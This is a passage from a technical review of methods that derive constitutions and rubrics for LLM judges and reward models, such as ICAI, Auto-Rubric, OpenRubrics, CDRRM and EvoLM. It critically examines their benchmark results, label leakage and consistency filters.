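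The last two steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues replaced them with a random choice among the clustered principles, agreement on the synthetic labels about cats, green and lemon ice cream fell from 87% to 52%. Deduplication had mixed effects. On some data, repeating similar principles improved agreement, perhaps because repetition helped overcome a judge's contrary preference.

### Seen and unseen pairs

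Most published ICAI results measure agreement on the same pairs the principles were derived from. The judge in the table below is GPT-3.5-Turbo for the synthetic labels and GPT-4o for the others, and each figure averages six runs. Chatbot Arena and PRISM contain human preferences between chatbot answers. For AlpacaEval, four annotators compared the answers to each instruction.

| Agreement with the labels (%) | Pairs tested | No principles | With principles |
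|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: cats, green, lemon | 30, seen | 38 | 87 |
| Synthetic: untruthful, useless, impolite | 30, seen | 0 | 84 |
| Chatbot Arena, user A | 12, seen | 83 | 93 |
| Chatbot Arena, user B | 9, seen | 89 | 94 |
| PRISM, group A | 30, seen | 58 | 77 |
| PRISM, group B | 80, seen | 57 | 61 |
| AlpacaEval | 65, unseen | 73 | 68 |
| AlpacaEval, labels reversed | 65, unseen | 27 | 66 |

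Five principles at 10 bits each take 50 bits, while the labels for 30 pairs take at most 30, so high agreement on those pairs doesn't rule out leakage. The improvement is about one pair for one Chatbot Arena user and half a pair for the other. The synthetic results are more convincing than their size suggests, because Findeis and colleagues knew the true principles and often found close equivalents in the constitutions.

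The PRISM groups come from two regions. Findeis and colleagues selected pairs in which group A preferred one chatbot and group B rejected another, then swapped the two groups' constitutions. With the other group's constitution, agreement fell to 50% for group A and 38% for group B, both below the judge's unaided level. The judge was evidently using the principles. Only held-out pairs can show whether the principles would also predict other choices by the same people.

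On the unseen AlpacaEval pairs, the constitution slightly reduced GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators. Findeis and colleagues had not expected an improvement, since the model's default preferences were already similar to the annotators', and they suggest that focusing on a short list of principles may make a judge miss finer distinctions. With the labels reversed, the constitution raised agreement from 27% to 66%. But inverting every verdict of the unaided judge gave 72%, so a one-bit instruction for the whole dataset, to pick the answer the judge would normally reject, would do better than the constitution. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can evoke an opposite persona, which also determines the model's choices in comparisons that the principles don't cover. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can follow a constitution that contradicts its default preferences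 (GPT-3.5-Turbo barely could), but gives little evidence of how much the individual principles contribute.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the principles carry information about new labels that the judge doesn't already apply by itself. Findeis and colleagues inferred one constitution from 100 pairs labelled for helpfulness and another from 100 pairs labelled for harmlessness, then tested both on 1,000 new pairs of each kind. Each constitution beat the unaided judge, GPT-4o-mini, on its own kind of pair but transferred poorly to the other.

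### Different constitutions, equal accuracy

In June 2026, Clifford and colleagues separated three roles in this process. A discoverer proposes principles, as the generator does. An annotator applies each principle to each pair and votes. An executor combines the votes, or the principles themselves, into a verdict. In ICAI the executor is an LLM judge with the constitution in its prompt. If one principle favours the safe answer to the jumper question and another favours the complete one, the list doesn't rank them, so the executor has to decide.

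They measured how much this matters by giving the same 30 principles to different executors, using three datasets and six LLMs. The LLM judge recovered 64.5% of the test labels and a majority vote over the principles recovered 60.7%, but the two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. LLMs also interpreted the same principle differently. When two LLMs both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time, compared with 80% for repeated runs of a single LLM.

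Majority vote was more accurate than the LLM judge on the training pairs (69.5% against 66.4%), but its accuracy fell by almost nine points on the test pairs. Overly narrow principles may explain the drop. In one run, with DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs and was right on both, but it applied to none of the 128 test pairs. Principles this narrow were admitted because the selection rewarded any gain in training accuracy. A threshold like the 10% in ICAI would have excluded them. They didn't hurt the LLM judge's accuracy (67% in training, 68% in the test), possibly because it relied mostly on its own preferences.

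Clifford and colleagues also tried a refinement, ICAI+, which discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones using pairs on which they fail. It raised majority vote to 64.6% on the test pairs and the LLM judge to 65.5%. The two then agreed on 78% of pairs, since better principles leave less for the executor to supply.

Clifford and colleagues' most awkward finding for ICAI is that very different constitutions can be almost equally accurate. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 produced principles about showing understanding of the user's concern, staying in character and discussing personal relationships. GPT-4o-mini produced principles about inviting the user to say more, giving practical advice on cash flow and not mentioning earlier failed recipes. With LLM judges, the first constitution recovered 65.7% of the held-out labels and the second 66.0%. They chose this example because the accuracies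 were so close, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

As with the rubric sets that Roy and colleagues compared, both constitutions may capture real standards, or the judges may be able to reach most of that accuracy without them. Clifford and colleagues don't report a judge's accuracy without a constitution, which would help to show which explanation is right. In their AlpacaEval test, GPT-4o recovered 64% of the labels with an ICAI constitution, whereas Findeis and colleagues found that it recovered 73% without one. The prompts and test pairs differ, so this only weakly suggests that the judges might have done as well alone.

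A principle that predicts labels need not be the reason for them. Suppose "prefer the shorter answer" and "prefer the answer that is safe for wool" give the same verdict on 90 of 100 pairs, and each is right on half of the other ten. The two principles are equally accurate, and no analysis of these labels can establish which one the annotator followed. To find out, a researcher would have to write new pairs in which the safe answer is longer. Even those pairs would show only what changes the annotator's choice, but not what the annotator was thinking. The AlpacaEval labels may have no single reason behind them, because Findeis and colleagues used the majority verdict of four people.

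Findeis and colleagues accept this limit and conclude only that a principle can be worth knowing about whether or not any annotator followed it. In their tests, the principle of preferring the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of the Chatbot Arena labels and matched 57% of those. Probably no annotator set out to reward padding, but a reward model trained on the same labels could learn to reward it. However, the lack of a principle describing a harmful pattern doesn't show that the pattern is absent from the data, because another list of principles could have predicted the labels equally well.

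### Are general criteria empty?

A principle shared by a whole dataset has to be fairly general, and researchers disagree about whether this is a strength. Clifford and colleagues object that broad principles leave the important decisions to the executor. The 2025 methods in which a generator writes a separate rubric for each pair avoid that problem, though some reinforcement learning work from late 2026 deliberately makes rubrics more general again. Xie and colleagues, whose method was first called Auto-Rubric, make the boldest claim for general criteria. With criteria inferred from 70 preference pairs, the untrained judge Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.20% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model trained on 26 million pairs.

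Auto-Rubric first writes criteria for individual pairs, using the consistency filter with up to ten rounds of revision. It then selects a varied subset. An embedding model turns the $n$ criteria of a candidate set into vectors, the columns of a matrix $E$, and the method measures how much space they span with the coding rate:

$$C(E) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Big(I + \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n}E^\top E\Big)$$

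where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. A single criterion with a vector of length 1 has a rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves it at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion, with a vector at right angles to the first, raises it to 1.10. The algorithm keeps adding the criterion that raises the rate most. New batches of pairs stopped contributing after 70 pairs and about 60 criteria, which Xie and colleagues then organised under five headings.

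The coding rate is computed without the labels, so sixty unrelated virtues that no annotator cared about would score well on it. Only the consistency filter links the rubric to preferences. By the earlier accounting, the rubric also takes up more bits than the 70 labels behind it, since it has about four checks under each heading at 10 bits per check. Evidence that it contains more than those labels has to come from its performance on separate benchmarks.

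The finished rubric looks much like the criteria that critics call generic. Its headings cover factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, completeness and fidelity to context. The checks are somewhat more specific. Under one, the judge should prefer answers that state their assumptions or ask for clarification when information is missing.

One can tell whether such a rubric is empty by comparing the judge's accuracy on held-out pairs with and without it, but not from its wording alone. Everything else must stay the same, including the number of votes. Xie and colleagues took the majority of ten votes on RewardBench 2 for every prompted judge, so the voting doesn't affect comparisons among them. The comparison with the trained reward model is somewhat unequal, because that model scores each answer in a single pass.

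| RewardBench 2 accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude-4-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 74.4 | 75.6 | 86.7 |
| Hand-written Arena-Hard prompt | 78.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| ICAI principles | 79.7 | 82.6 | 86.2 |
| Auto-Rubric, 70 pairs | 80.9 | 82.3 | 86.9 |

Auto-Rubric shows that general criteria can be informative. Its criteria pass the test for both Qwen judges, and the larger judge gained about as much as the smaller one. The scores varied by less than half a point across five repetitions with different preference pairs, so chance doesn't explain the gains.

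The table weakens the claim about 70 pairs. A prompt adapted from Arena-Hard, another benchmark, also lifted Qwen3-8B above the trained reward model, and with Qwen3-32B it did better than Auto-Rubric, although Auto-Rubric had the higher average over four benchmarks. People wrote that prompt without inferring anything from the 70 pairs. A complete judging prompt may change more than the criteria, so its gain may not come from the criteria alone. Choosing criteria at random from the pool, instead of by coding rate, still brought Qwen3-32B to 79.1%, about half of the full gain. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving the judge any sensible list. The trained model in the comparison also isn't the strongest of its kind, since a related Skywork model based on Llama reached 86.5%.

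Claude-4-Sonnet gained only 0.2 points from the same rubric and 1.2 from a version inferred from another dataset, presumably because it already applied most of these standards. Llama-3.1-8B, a weak judge, rose only from 43.8% to 45.4%, probably because it couldn't apply the criteria well. A general list helps most when a judge can follow it but doesn't already do so unprompted.

The gain also depends on the prompts. With Qwen3-32B, the rubric added 25 points on RewardBench 2's subset of ambiguous "ties", 10 on safety and 9 on factual accuracy, but only 0.6 on mathematics. For this judge, criteria that are informative about safety questions are close to empty for mathematics problems.

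## 2025: Criteria written with the preferred answer in view

A rubric written for one prompt can be more specific than a list of criteria for a whole dataset. In 2025, researchers began to produce such rubrics in bulk. They gave a strong LLM the prompt, both responses and the label, and asked which criteria separate the winner from the loser. Seeing both responses gives the generator concrete differences to use, but it also lets the generator copy from the winning response.

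### Asking what separates two responses

Contrastive rubric generation, as *OpenRubrics* named the method in October 2025, has three steps. The generator is GPT-4.1-Mini.

1. It lists what the prompt explicitly demands, such as a length or a format. These demands become hard rules.
2. It notes specific reasons why the response marked "chosen" is better than the one marked "rejected".
3. It turns each note into a general statement about good answers. These statements become principles.

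For example, a note that the chosen response correctly calls Zeus a myth could become a principle about factual accuracy.

The preference labels come from different sources. For general chat, each pair contains the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in UltraFeedback. For some instruction-following data, programs check whether a response meets the constraints. For science and medicine, two existing reward models rank the responses, so those rubrics explain the reward models' choices rather than a person's.

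The argument for showing the generator contrasting responses is that an LLM given only the prompt tends to list qualities that nearly every decent answer has. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Support Vector Rubrics* that such rubrics describe good responses, whereas a judge needs criteria that distinguish between close candidates. A generator that has to explain how two particular responses differ can't answer "clear and complete" if that describes both.

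*OpenRubrics* supports this with Rubric-RM, a rubric generator and a judge, both trained from Qwen-3-8B on the contrastive rubrics. Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% over ten benchmark scores, compared with 57.7% when the untrained model wrote and applied its own rubrics. The paper credits contrast and filtering for the difference. But the training also taught Rubric-RM to imitate two stronger models, GPT-4.1-Mini for rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite for verdicts. When those two models wrote and applied rubrics on the benchmarks without labels, they averaged 71.3%. Imitation alone could therefore explain most of the gain.

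Two papers from 2026 test contrast more directly. In *CDRRM*, a teacher model diagnoses each response separately, quoting the passages that meet or break a requirement. It then condenses the two diagnoses into a short rubric. Sun and colleagues collect contrastive rules from 36,591 preference pairs into a bank of about 1,000 and select six of them for each new prompt. Their main test is *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,147 difficult pairs with human-written rubrics.

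| Accuracy (%) | No rubric | Rubrics without the contrast step | Rubrics with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CDRRM*, average of three benchmarks | 76.4 | 79.0 | 85.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, RubricBench | 55.2 | 73.5 | 82.8 |

The trained generator in *CDRRM* reads both responses at test time, though not the label. It can therefore pick the better response first and then write criteria that lead the judge to that choice. The accuracy may reflect the generator's own choice more than the rubric's value as a standard. Having the trained generator pick the winner directly would help to separate the two. The ablation removes only the separate diagnoses, so it doesn't measure what the label contributes.

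The bank built by Sun and colleagues avoids this problem because it selects rules using only the prompt. Replacing the contrastive request with "what makes a good response" lowered accuracy by 9.3 points. That is good evidence that contrast helps, but the learned weights mattered more, since accuracy fell to 64.3% when the six selected rules counted equally. The version without contrast still scored 14.5 points higher than rubrics that the same judge wrote afresh for each prompt (59.0%). Much of the improvement seems to come from using thousands of labels to learn which rules to trust.

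### A filter that tests a rubric on its own source

Both *OpenRubrics* and *CDRRM* apply a consistency filter before training. In *OpenRubrics*, a prompt $i$ may have a ranked list of several responses. An LLM judge compares every pair $(a,b)$ in the set of pairs $P_i$ with the rubric at hand, and the rubric passes if

$$\text{Acc}_i = \frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P_i}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{l}_{ab} = l_{ab}\big] \;\ge\; 0.5$$

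where $\hat{l}_{ab}$ is the judge's verdict and $l_{ab}$ the label. With two responses there is only one comparison, which the judge has to get right. With four responses there are six comparisons, and three correct verdicts are enough. A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would pass 66% of the time. The filter then also drops each comparison that the judge got wrong, so the training data contains only correct verdicts.

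Neither paper reports how many rubrics the filter removed or includes a version trained without it, so the filter's contribution to accuracy is unknown. GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite reached 71.3% without labels. As a rough guess, if the training pairs were as hard as the benchmarks, the filter would remove about three in ten rubrics written without the label, and probably fewer of those written with it.

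The filter does remove rubrics that favour the losing response and rubrics that the judge can't apply. But a rule copied from the winner, like the tea-towel criterion, gets through. One prompt in *OpenRubrics* asks whether direct air carbon capture is a significant financial venture, and wants a quotation from a recent source with its publication date. The preferred response says yes and quotes a BloombergNEF report of 16 May 2024. The other cites a study in *Nature Energy* and, according to the judge, never explicitly takes a position. Consider two rules, the first invented and the second close to one that Rubric-RM wrote:

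- "The answer cites a BloombergNEF report from May 2024."
- "The answer states explicitly whether direct air capture is a significant financial venture."

Both rules recover the label, so both pass. Suppose two new answers to the same prompt arrive. One says no and quotes a dated newspaper article. The other mentions the BloombergNEF report but only lists arguments on each side. The BloombergNEF rule picks the evasive answer, and the rule about taking a position picks the better one.

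The filter even increases the share of rubrics with copied details. Suppose a generator wrote 100 rubrics of each kind for the 100 prompts in the invented example. The filter would keep 96 with copied details, 83 with real standards and 71 that say "be clear and helpful". Rubrics with copied details would grow from 33% to 38% of the set that the next generator learns from, while those with real standards would stay at 33%.

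Testing a rubric on other responses to the same prompt requires more labels, but some already exist. *OpenRubrics* uses only the best and worst responses from UltraFeedback, so the remaining scored responses could be used for testing. Its version for ranked lists doesn't test on unseen responses, because the generator is given every response that the filter later compares.

Some details would rightly pass such a test. One *CDRRM* example asks for the radius $r$ of four equal circles that surround a circle of radius 1. The rubric requires $r = 1+\sqrt{2}$, which also appears in the preferred response. This requirement applies to every answer to the problem, whether or not the generator copied it from that response. If the generator had copied a wrong value, correct new answers would have exposed the mistake.

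The filter also removes pairs from the training data when the judge prefers the wrong response with or without the rubric, although these are the pairs on which the judge most needs help. By contrast, after each round of training, Sun and colleagues look for pairs that their model gets wrong or barely gets right, which they call support pairs, and prompt an LLM for new contrastive rules on those. Using all pairs instead lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 77.6%.

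Their scoring also tests each rule on more than its source. For a pair of responses, they compute a margin

$$F(x,y_A,y_B) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, d_i(x,y_A,y_B)$$

Here $d_i$ is positive if rule $i$ favours A and negative if it favours B. It is 1.25 when only A passes the rule and the judge also prefers A on it, and 0.25 when both pass but A is slightly better. The factor $\alpha_i(x)$ depends only on the words of the prompt and is zero for most rules. The weight $w_i$ is the same for all prompts. Training adjusts $\alpha$ and $w$ to make the margin positive whenever A is the preferred response.

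One of the rules in the top tenth by weight checks whether the response gives the probability of hitting exactly two shots as $6p^2(1-p)^2$. A rule copied from one response should get little weight if it has to be useful across thousands of pairs. This one probably ranks high because $\alpha$ can switch it on for its source prompt and off everywhere else, so being useless elsewhere doesn't reduce its weight. The fitting also includes the source pairs.

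These leftovers did little harm on RubricBench, where the selector chose the bank's 27 science and mathematics rules only twice in about 45,700 selections. (That total is too large for 1,147 pairs with six rules each, so only the proportions are informative.) Nearly two thirds of the selections were safety rules or general rules about qualities such as accuracy and conciseness, even though the bank began with contrasts between particular answers.

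### Instructions against copying

Since the filter doesn't catch copied details, the main safeguard is the generator's prompt. *OpenRubrics* bans topic-specific items and references to a response by its number, such as "Response 1 is better". *CDRRM* requires each rule to be checkable on a single answer, which excludes comparative wording such as "more detailed than the other response". It also bans names, numbers and sentences taken from an answer, unless the user's instruction requires them.

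*CDRRM* goes further and forbids the generator to assume from any label which answer is better. But the output form in the same prompt has an expected-winner field already filled in with "A". If the preferred response always appears as A at this stage, the prompt gives the generator the label anyway.

Neither paper counts violations, so it is hard to say how well the bans work. The rubric that states $r = 1+\sqrt{2}$ shows that the ban didn't reliably carry over to *CDRRM*'s trained generator, which wrote it. The generator's own instructions don't repeat the ban, so the ban had to take effect through the training examples.

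A generator that sees no responses can still solve the task and put its solution in the rubric. A wrong solution would make the judge reject correct answers. In Sun and colleagues' comparison method, the judge writes its own rubrics, and they forbid it to answer the prompt, invent details about the responses or reveal a guessed answer key. These rubrics can't leak a label, but they raised accuracy on RubricBench by only 3.8 points over using no rubric.

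Sun and colleagues also re-run a method from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling for Open-Ended Tasks* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which draws rubrics from sampled responses. Shen and colleagues attribute the weakness of rubrics written from the prompt alone to missing aspects of quality, misaligned or overlapping criteria, and correlated items that count the same quality twice. In the re-run, their method scored 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% for prompt-only rubrics. A competitor's reproduction is weak evidence, but it suggests that access to responses doesn't guarantee useful criteria.

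### What a student can learn from the prompt alone

New prompts come without labels, and a rubric is most useful if it exists before the responses do. *OpenRubrics* therefore trains a student generator to reproduce the teacher's rubric from the prompt alone. The student can't leak a label at test time because it receives neither the label nor the responses, but the rubrics it learns from contain information that isn't in the prompt.

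Let $z$ be the teacher's rubric and $v$ the two responses with their label. If $g(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the student gives the rubric, its average loss is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log g(z \mid x)\big] \;\ge\; H(z \mid x) = H(z \mid x, v) + I(z; v \mid x)$$

The term $H(z \mid x, v)$ is the variation in the teacher's wording when everything else is fixed. The term $I(z; v \mid x)$ is the information the rubric contains about the pair beyond what the prompt provides, and training cannot remove it. The best possible student reproduces the distribution of rubrics the teacher would write for this prompt, averaged over all the pairs the teacher might have been given.

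Suppose, as an invented example, that the training set has 100 similar prompts about stains. For 40 of them, the teacher's rubric includes "safe for the fabric", and for each of the other 60 it includes a different detail copied from the winning response. A student that samples from what it has learned will write some unfounded detail about 60% of the time, while one that always chooses the most likely wording will nearly always write "safe for the fabric". *OpenRubrics* generates rubrics at temperature zero, choosing the most likely word at each step, so its student should tend towards generic criteria.

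In this example, the average is the real standard, and the copied details drop out because they don't recur. But if the teacher's rubrics share nothing more specific than "be clear and helpful", the student will write that instead.

The examples in *OpenRubrics* look more like averages than guesses. One prompt is for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Rubric-RM's hard rules repeat the request, and its principles are sensory language, original expressions and a consistent tone. The paragraph limit decided the comparison, and the deciding rule in the air-capture example also came from the prompt. A generator could have written either rule without having learned from contrasts. Two hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but the benchmark scores are consistent with them, since the student did about as well as its teachers did without labels.

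*CDRRM* tests how much the individual items in such rubrics matter. Most rubrics in existing datasets had at least seven items. Randomly removing up to three of them and retraining the reward model changed validation accuracy by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%. The paper concludes that many items are redundant, but a judge that paid little attention to its rubric would produce the same result.

There is less evidence of guessing. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model-written rubric for a database conversion program requires a software library that the user never mentioned. That may be a guess, but the rubric wasn't written by a student trained on contrastive rubrics, so distillation can't have caused it. One could measure guessing by counting how often a student's rubric contains requirements that neither the prompt nor good new answers support, but neither *OpenRubrics* nor *CDRRM*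 reports such a count.

The *CDRRM* student reads the responses, so it doesn't have to guess. It also learns from few examples, averaging 85.6% after 1,000 and 86.0% after 12,000. But it needs a new rubric for every pair of responses, whereas a prompt-only rubric can be reused for any number of responses to the same prompt.

### Human rubrics written without the responses

RubricBench provides a human-written standard against which all of these rubrics can be compared. To prevent leakage, Zhang and colleagues had annotators write two to ten yes-or-no requirements for each prompt without seeing the responses. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The table compares judges that received no rubric, a rubric written by the same model, or the human rubric.

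| RubricBench accuracy (%) | No rubric | Model's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Across seven judges, human rubrics were 22 to 28 points better than the models' own. This weakens the case for contrast, because people wrote highly discriminating criteria from the prompt alone. However, Zhang and colleagues spot-checked some rubrics against other model responses, so the process wasn't entirely blind to how models answer. Contrast may still help an LLM identify what a person would infer from the request.

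Using more computation to sample extra rubrics didn't improve GPT-4o-mini's score, which was 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash scored 58.0% with its own full rubrics but 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human requirements per prompt.

Zhang and colleagues measured rubric fidelity by matching generated requirements with human ones. They ran the *OpenRubrics* method by prompting alone, without its trained student model. It produced 15.4 requirements per prompt and covered 47.5% of the human requirements, but 72.6% of its requirements matched no human one. Auto-Rubric covered 40.4%, with 76.2% unmatched. The best of the five methods, CheckEval, covered 53.8%, possibly because it starts from high-level criteria that people chose.

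Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched share a hallucination rate, which is too harsh. Most human rubrics have four to six items. If each of five human items had one counterpart in a list of 15, two thirds of the list would be unmatched even if every item were sensible. The coverage figures are stronger evidence of a problem, because a list's length can't explain why it misses half of the human requirements.

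They also rated each requirement from 1 to 5 for how strict it is and how necessary it is to the request. Average ratings were similar for the human and model-written requirements. But 17.9% of the model-written requirements got the lowest necessity rating, compared with 10.1% of the human ones, and 12.8% got the highest strictness rating, compared with 7.7%. Strictness and necessity were also less correlated in the models' rubrics (0.13, compared with 0.31 in the human ones).

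In one example, a model-written rubric misses that the user has left out the interest rate. The user writes only "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks for the rate. On safety prompts, judges were right only 25% to 39% of the time with model-written rubrics, compared with 89% to 95% with human rubrics, which specify when a response should refuse.

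The way Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs complicates the comparison. They looked for pairs in which the rejected response was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted or more confident in tone. They also looked for complex prompts and flawed reasoning. DeepSeek-v3.2 without a rubric was therefore right less than half the time, and reversing all its verdicts would have given 61.2% accuracy, more than it achieved with its own rubrics. On such pairs, a rule may help simply by making the judge penalize length and polish.

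This matters for the claim by Sun and colleagues that their bank nearly closes the gap to human rubrics. The same judge scored 82.8% with the bank and 83.1% with human rubrics, but it reached 81.5% with a single rule per prompt. On three general benchmarks, the bank raised the judge's average only from 87.0% to 87.2%. One explanation is that a few rules against padding account for most of the gain on RubricBench. Always choosing the shorter response would be a useful baseline.

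Like the different constitutions for one dataset, the bank and the human rubrics reach similar accuracy with different standards. They gave different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction. The bank's rules favored a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten text because none of them checked whether the response had done the task.

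Even with human rubrics, most judges were wrong on at least 15% of the pairs. Some of these errors come from ambiguous preferences, and others from judges not following the rubric. In one case Zhang and colleagues describe, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one response lacked it, but still chose that response for its better explanation.

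## Early 2026: Training written criteria as latent variables

A generator that learns by imitating a stronger model's rubrics gets no signal about whether its own rubrics help a judge. In early 2026, several groups added that signal by treating the written criterion as a latent variable, like the code in a VAE, and training on whether a judge that used the criterion recovered the label. Two of the methods start from the evidence lower bound. The bound doesn't specify what the generator may see while it writes, and what it sees affects which kinds of empty criteria it can produce.

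### A lower bound with text as the code

For one preference pair and a written criterion $z$, the bound is

$$\log p(l \mid x, y_A, y_B) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(l \mid x, y_A, y_B, z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the generator's distribution over texts, and $p(z)$ is the prior, a language model that writes criteria without knowing the label. The two terms work as in a VAE. The gap between the two sides is again the divergence of $q$ from the true posterior given the responses and the label.

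*EvoLM* uses $q(z \mid x)$, so its generator is given only the prompt. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses $q(z \mid x, y_A, y_B, l)$, so its generator is also given both responses (images, in this case) and the label. A generator given only the prompt can't match the true posterior, which leaves the bound loose, but it also can't copy from the winning response. Adding the responses and the label lets the generator close this gap, but it can do so by naming the winner.

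Suppose the criterion is just the label. Suppose also that the prior, which is conditioned on both responses, is as uncertain about the winner as the unaided judge in the invented example of 100 prompts (0.61 nats). The judge then predicts the label perfectly, the KL averages 0.61 nats, and the bound is −0.61. A model that predicted the label directly, with no criterion, would get the same score. The objective therefore doesn't penalise a criterion that names the winner. It favours a real standard only if the standard helps the model predict the label better than it could directly.

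### A gain of 0.69 nats and a KL of 30

A criterion can gain at most 0.69 nats on one label, but the sentence that states it can add far more KL. The wool criterion from the jumper example has 18 words. If a base model gives each word about a 19% probability, a generator that always writes this sentence has a KL of 30 nats. The table assumes that the wool criterion raises the judge's probability for the right answer from 50% to 80% and the generator knows the label.

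| Invented figures, in nats | Gain on the label | KL | Net gain, full weight | Net gain, weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the prior writes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Be clear and helpful" | 0 | 3 | −3.00 | 0.00 |
| The wool criterion | 0.47 | 30 | −29.53 | 0.44 |
| "Response A is the better answer" | 0.69 | 15 | −14.31 | 0.68 |

With the KL term at full weight, the generator does best by copying the prior. Varying its wording could lower the KL, because then only the rarity of the idea counts. But if one in 20 of the prior's criteria concerns fabric safety, always writing about it still adds 3 nats. A perfect criterion would be worth writing every time only if the prior already produced it at least half the time.

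When the KL term has full weight, Bayes' rule gives the best distribution by multiplying each criterion's prior probability by the judge's probability for the correct label, then rescaling. If the judge averages 50% under the prior, no criterion can become more than twice as common as before. A criterion's advantage over a useless one is also limited to a factor of 2. With a weight of $\beta$ on the KL term, this second limit becomes $2^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.001$ it is $2^{1000}$, which is no limit in practice.

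At a weight of 0.001, the criterion that names the winner scores highest. Hiding the label from the generator prevents this, because the generator then has to guess the winner. If the judge gives the named response a probability of 99%, naming a guessed winner loses an average of 1.6 nats, so the wool criterion becomes the best choice.

*EvoLM* gives the KL term full weight in deriving its objective but trains with a KL coefficient of 0.001. It also replaces the log-probability with a reward of 0.7 times the margin between the judge's two scores, plus 0.3 for valid formatting. A KL of 30 nats then subtracts 0.03, which a rise of about 0.04 in the margin would offset, although this comparison is approximate because the training algorithm rescales rewards. The prior therefore constrains the generator very little, and leakage has to be prevented by limiting the generator's input.

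### Rubrics written from the prompt alone

*EvoLM* uses the same model, Qwen3-8B, to answer prompts (as the "policy") and to write a weighted rubric for each prompt. A frozen judge, the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, reads the rubric and a single response and gives a score between 0 and 1. Training switches between two phases every 50 steps.

1. The generator writes one rubric per prompt, the policy samples eight responses, and the judge's scores serve as rewards for the policy.
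2. The method pairs a new response with one that the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier and assumes that the newer one is better. The generator samples eight rubrics for the prompt, and each earns a reward that grows with the judge's score margin between the two responses.

Both phases use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that makes outputs more likely if they score above the average of their group. No person labels any pair. Since the rubric comes from the prompt alone, every training step resembles a held-out prediction test.

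Because the judge is frozen, differences in its score reflect the rubrics. On RewardBench 2, where most items have four candidate answers and a random choice is right 25% of the time, the judge scored 26.2% with rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B, 36.6% with rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 46.0% with rubrics from the trained generator. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, training the generator raised the score from 39.7% to 62.4%. But the main comparison has no run without a rubric. Xie and colleagues measured 74.4% for Qwen3-8B with no criteria, though with ten votes and a different prompt. Scoring each response against a rubric, even a trained one, may therefore be less accurate than comparing the responses directly.

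The rubrics also became less vague by one measure. Criteria of 40 characters or fewer, usually bare headings such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 21.9% of the total to 0.3%, while criteria that state a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. But length is a crude test. The final rubric for someone who feels constant dread still includes "an empathetic, non-judgmental, and supportive tone", which is longer than a heading but fits almost any message about distress.

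Many of the specific values are answers to the problem. For the largest area of a rectangle with perimeter 48, the trained generator puts 80% of the weight on whether the response gives 144. This isn't label leakage, because the generator solved the problem itself and the requirement applies to every response. The requirement lets a small judge match a number instead of checking a proof. But if the generator gets the answer wrong, the judge will penalise correct responses. The same model also writes the policy's responses, so it is likely to repeat the mistake there and be rewarded for it. With the small judge, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 54.0% on the mathematics problems in RewardBench 2 but stayed at 30.4% on those in JudgeBench, a benchmark of factual and logical correctness.

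A generator could also widen the margin by describing habits of the newer policy, such as longer answers, instead of quality. Tests on labels from other sources suggest that such habits don't explain the whole increase. On HealthBench, the trained rubrics agreed with expert rubrics on which of two medical answers was better 58.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the untrained generator's rubrics and 50% for chance.

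The policy's results are only limited evidence of the rubrics' quality. The policy averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for one trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics, but a single coding benchmark, HumanEval+, accounts for 2.3 points of the 2.6-point difference. One ablation rewarded only correct rankings, not margins or formatting. By the end of training, only 23% of its rubrics were in a valid format, yet the policy averaged 69.5%. With a still smaller judge, which scored 22.1% on RewardBench 2, no better than chance, the policy reached 67.9%, so much of the improvement probably doesn't depend on what the rubrics contain. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2 but produced the weakest policy, at 59.7%, which *EvoLM* attributes to overoptimisation.

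### Training the judge as well

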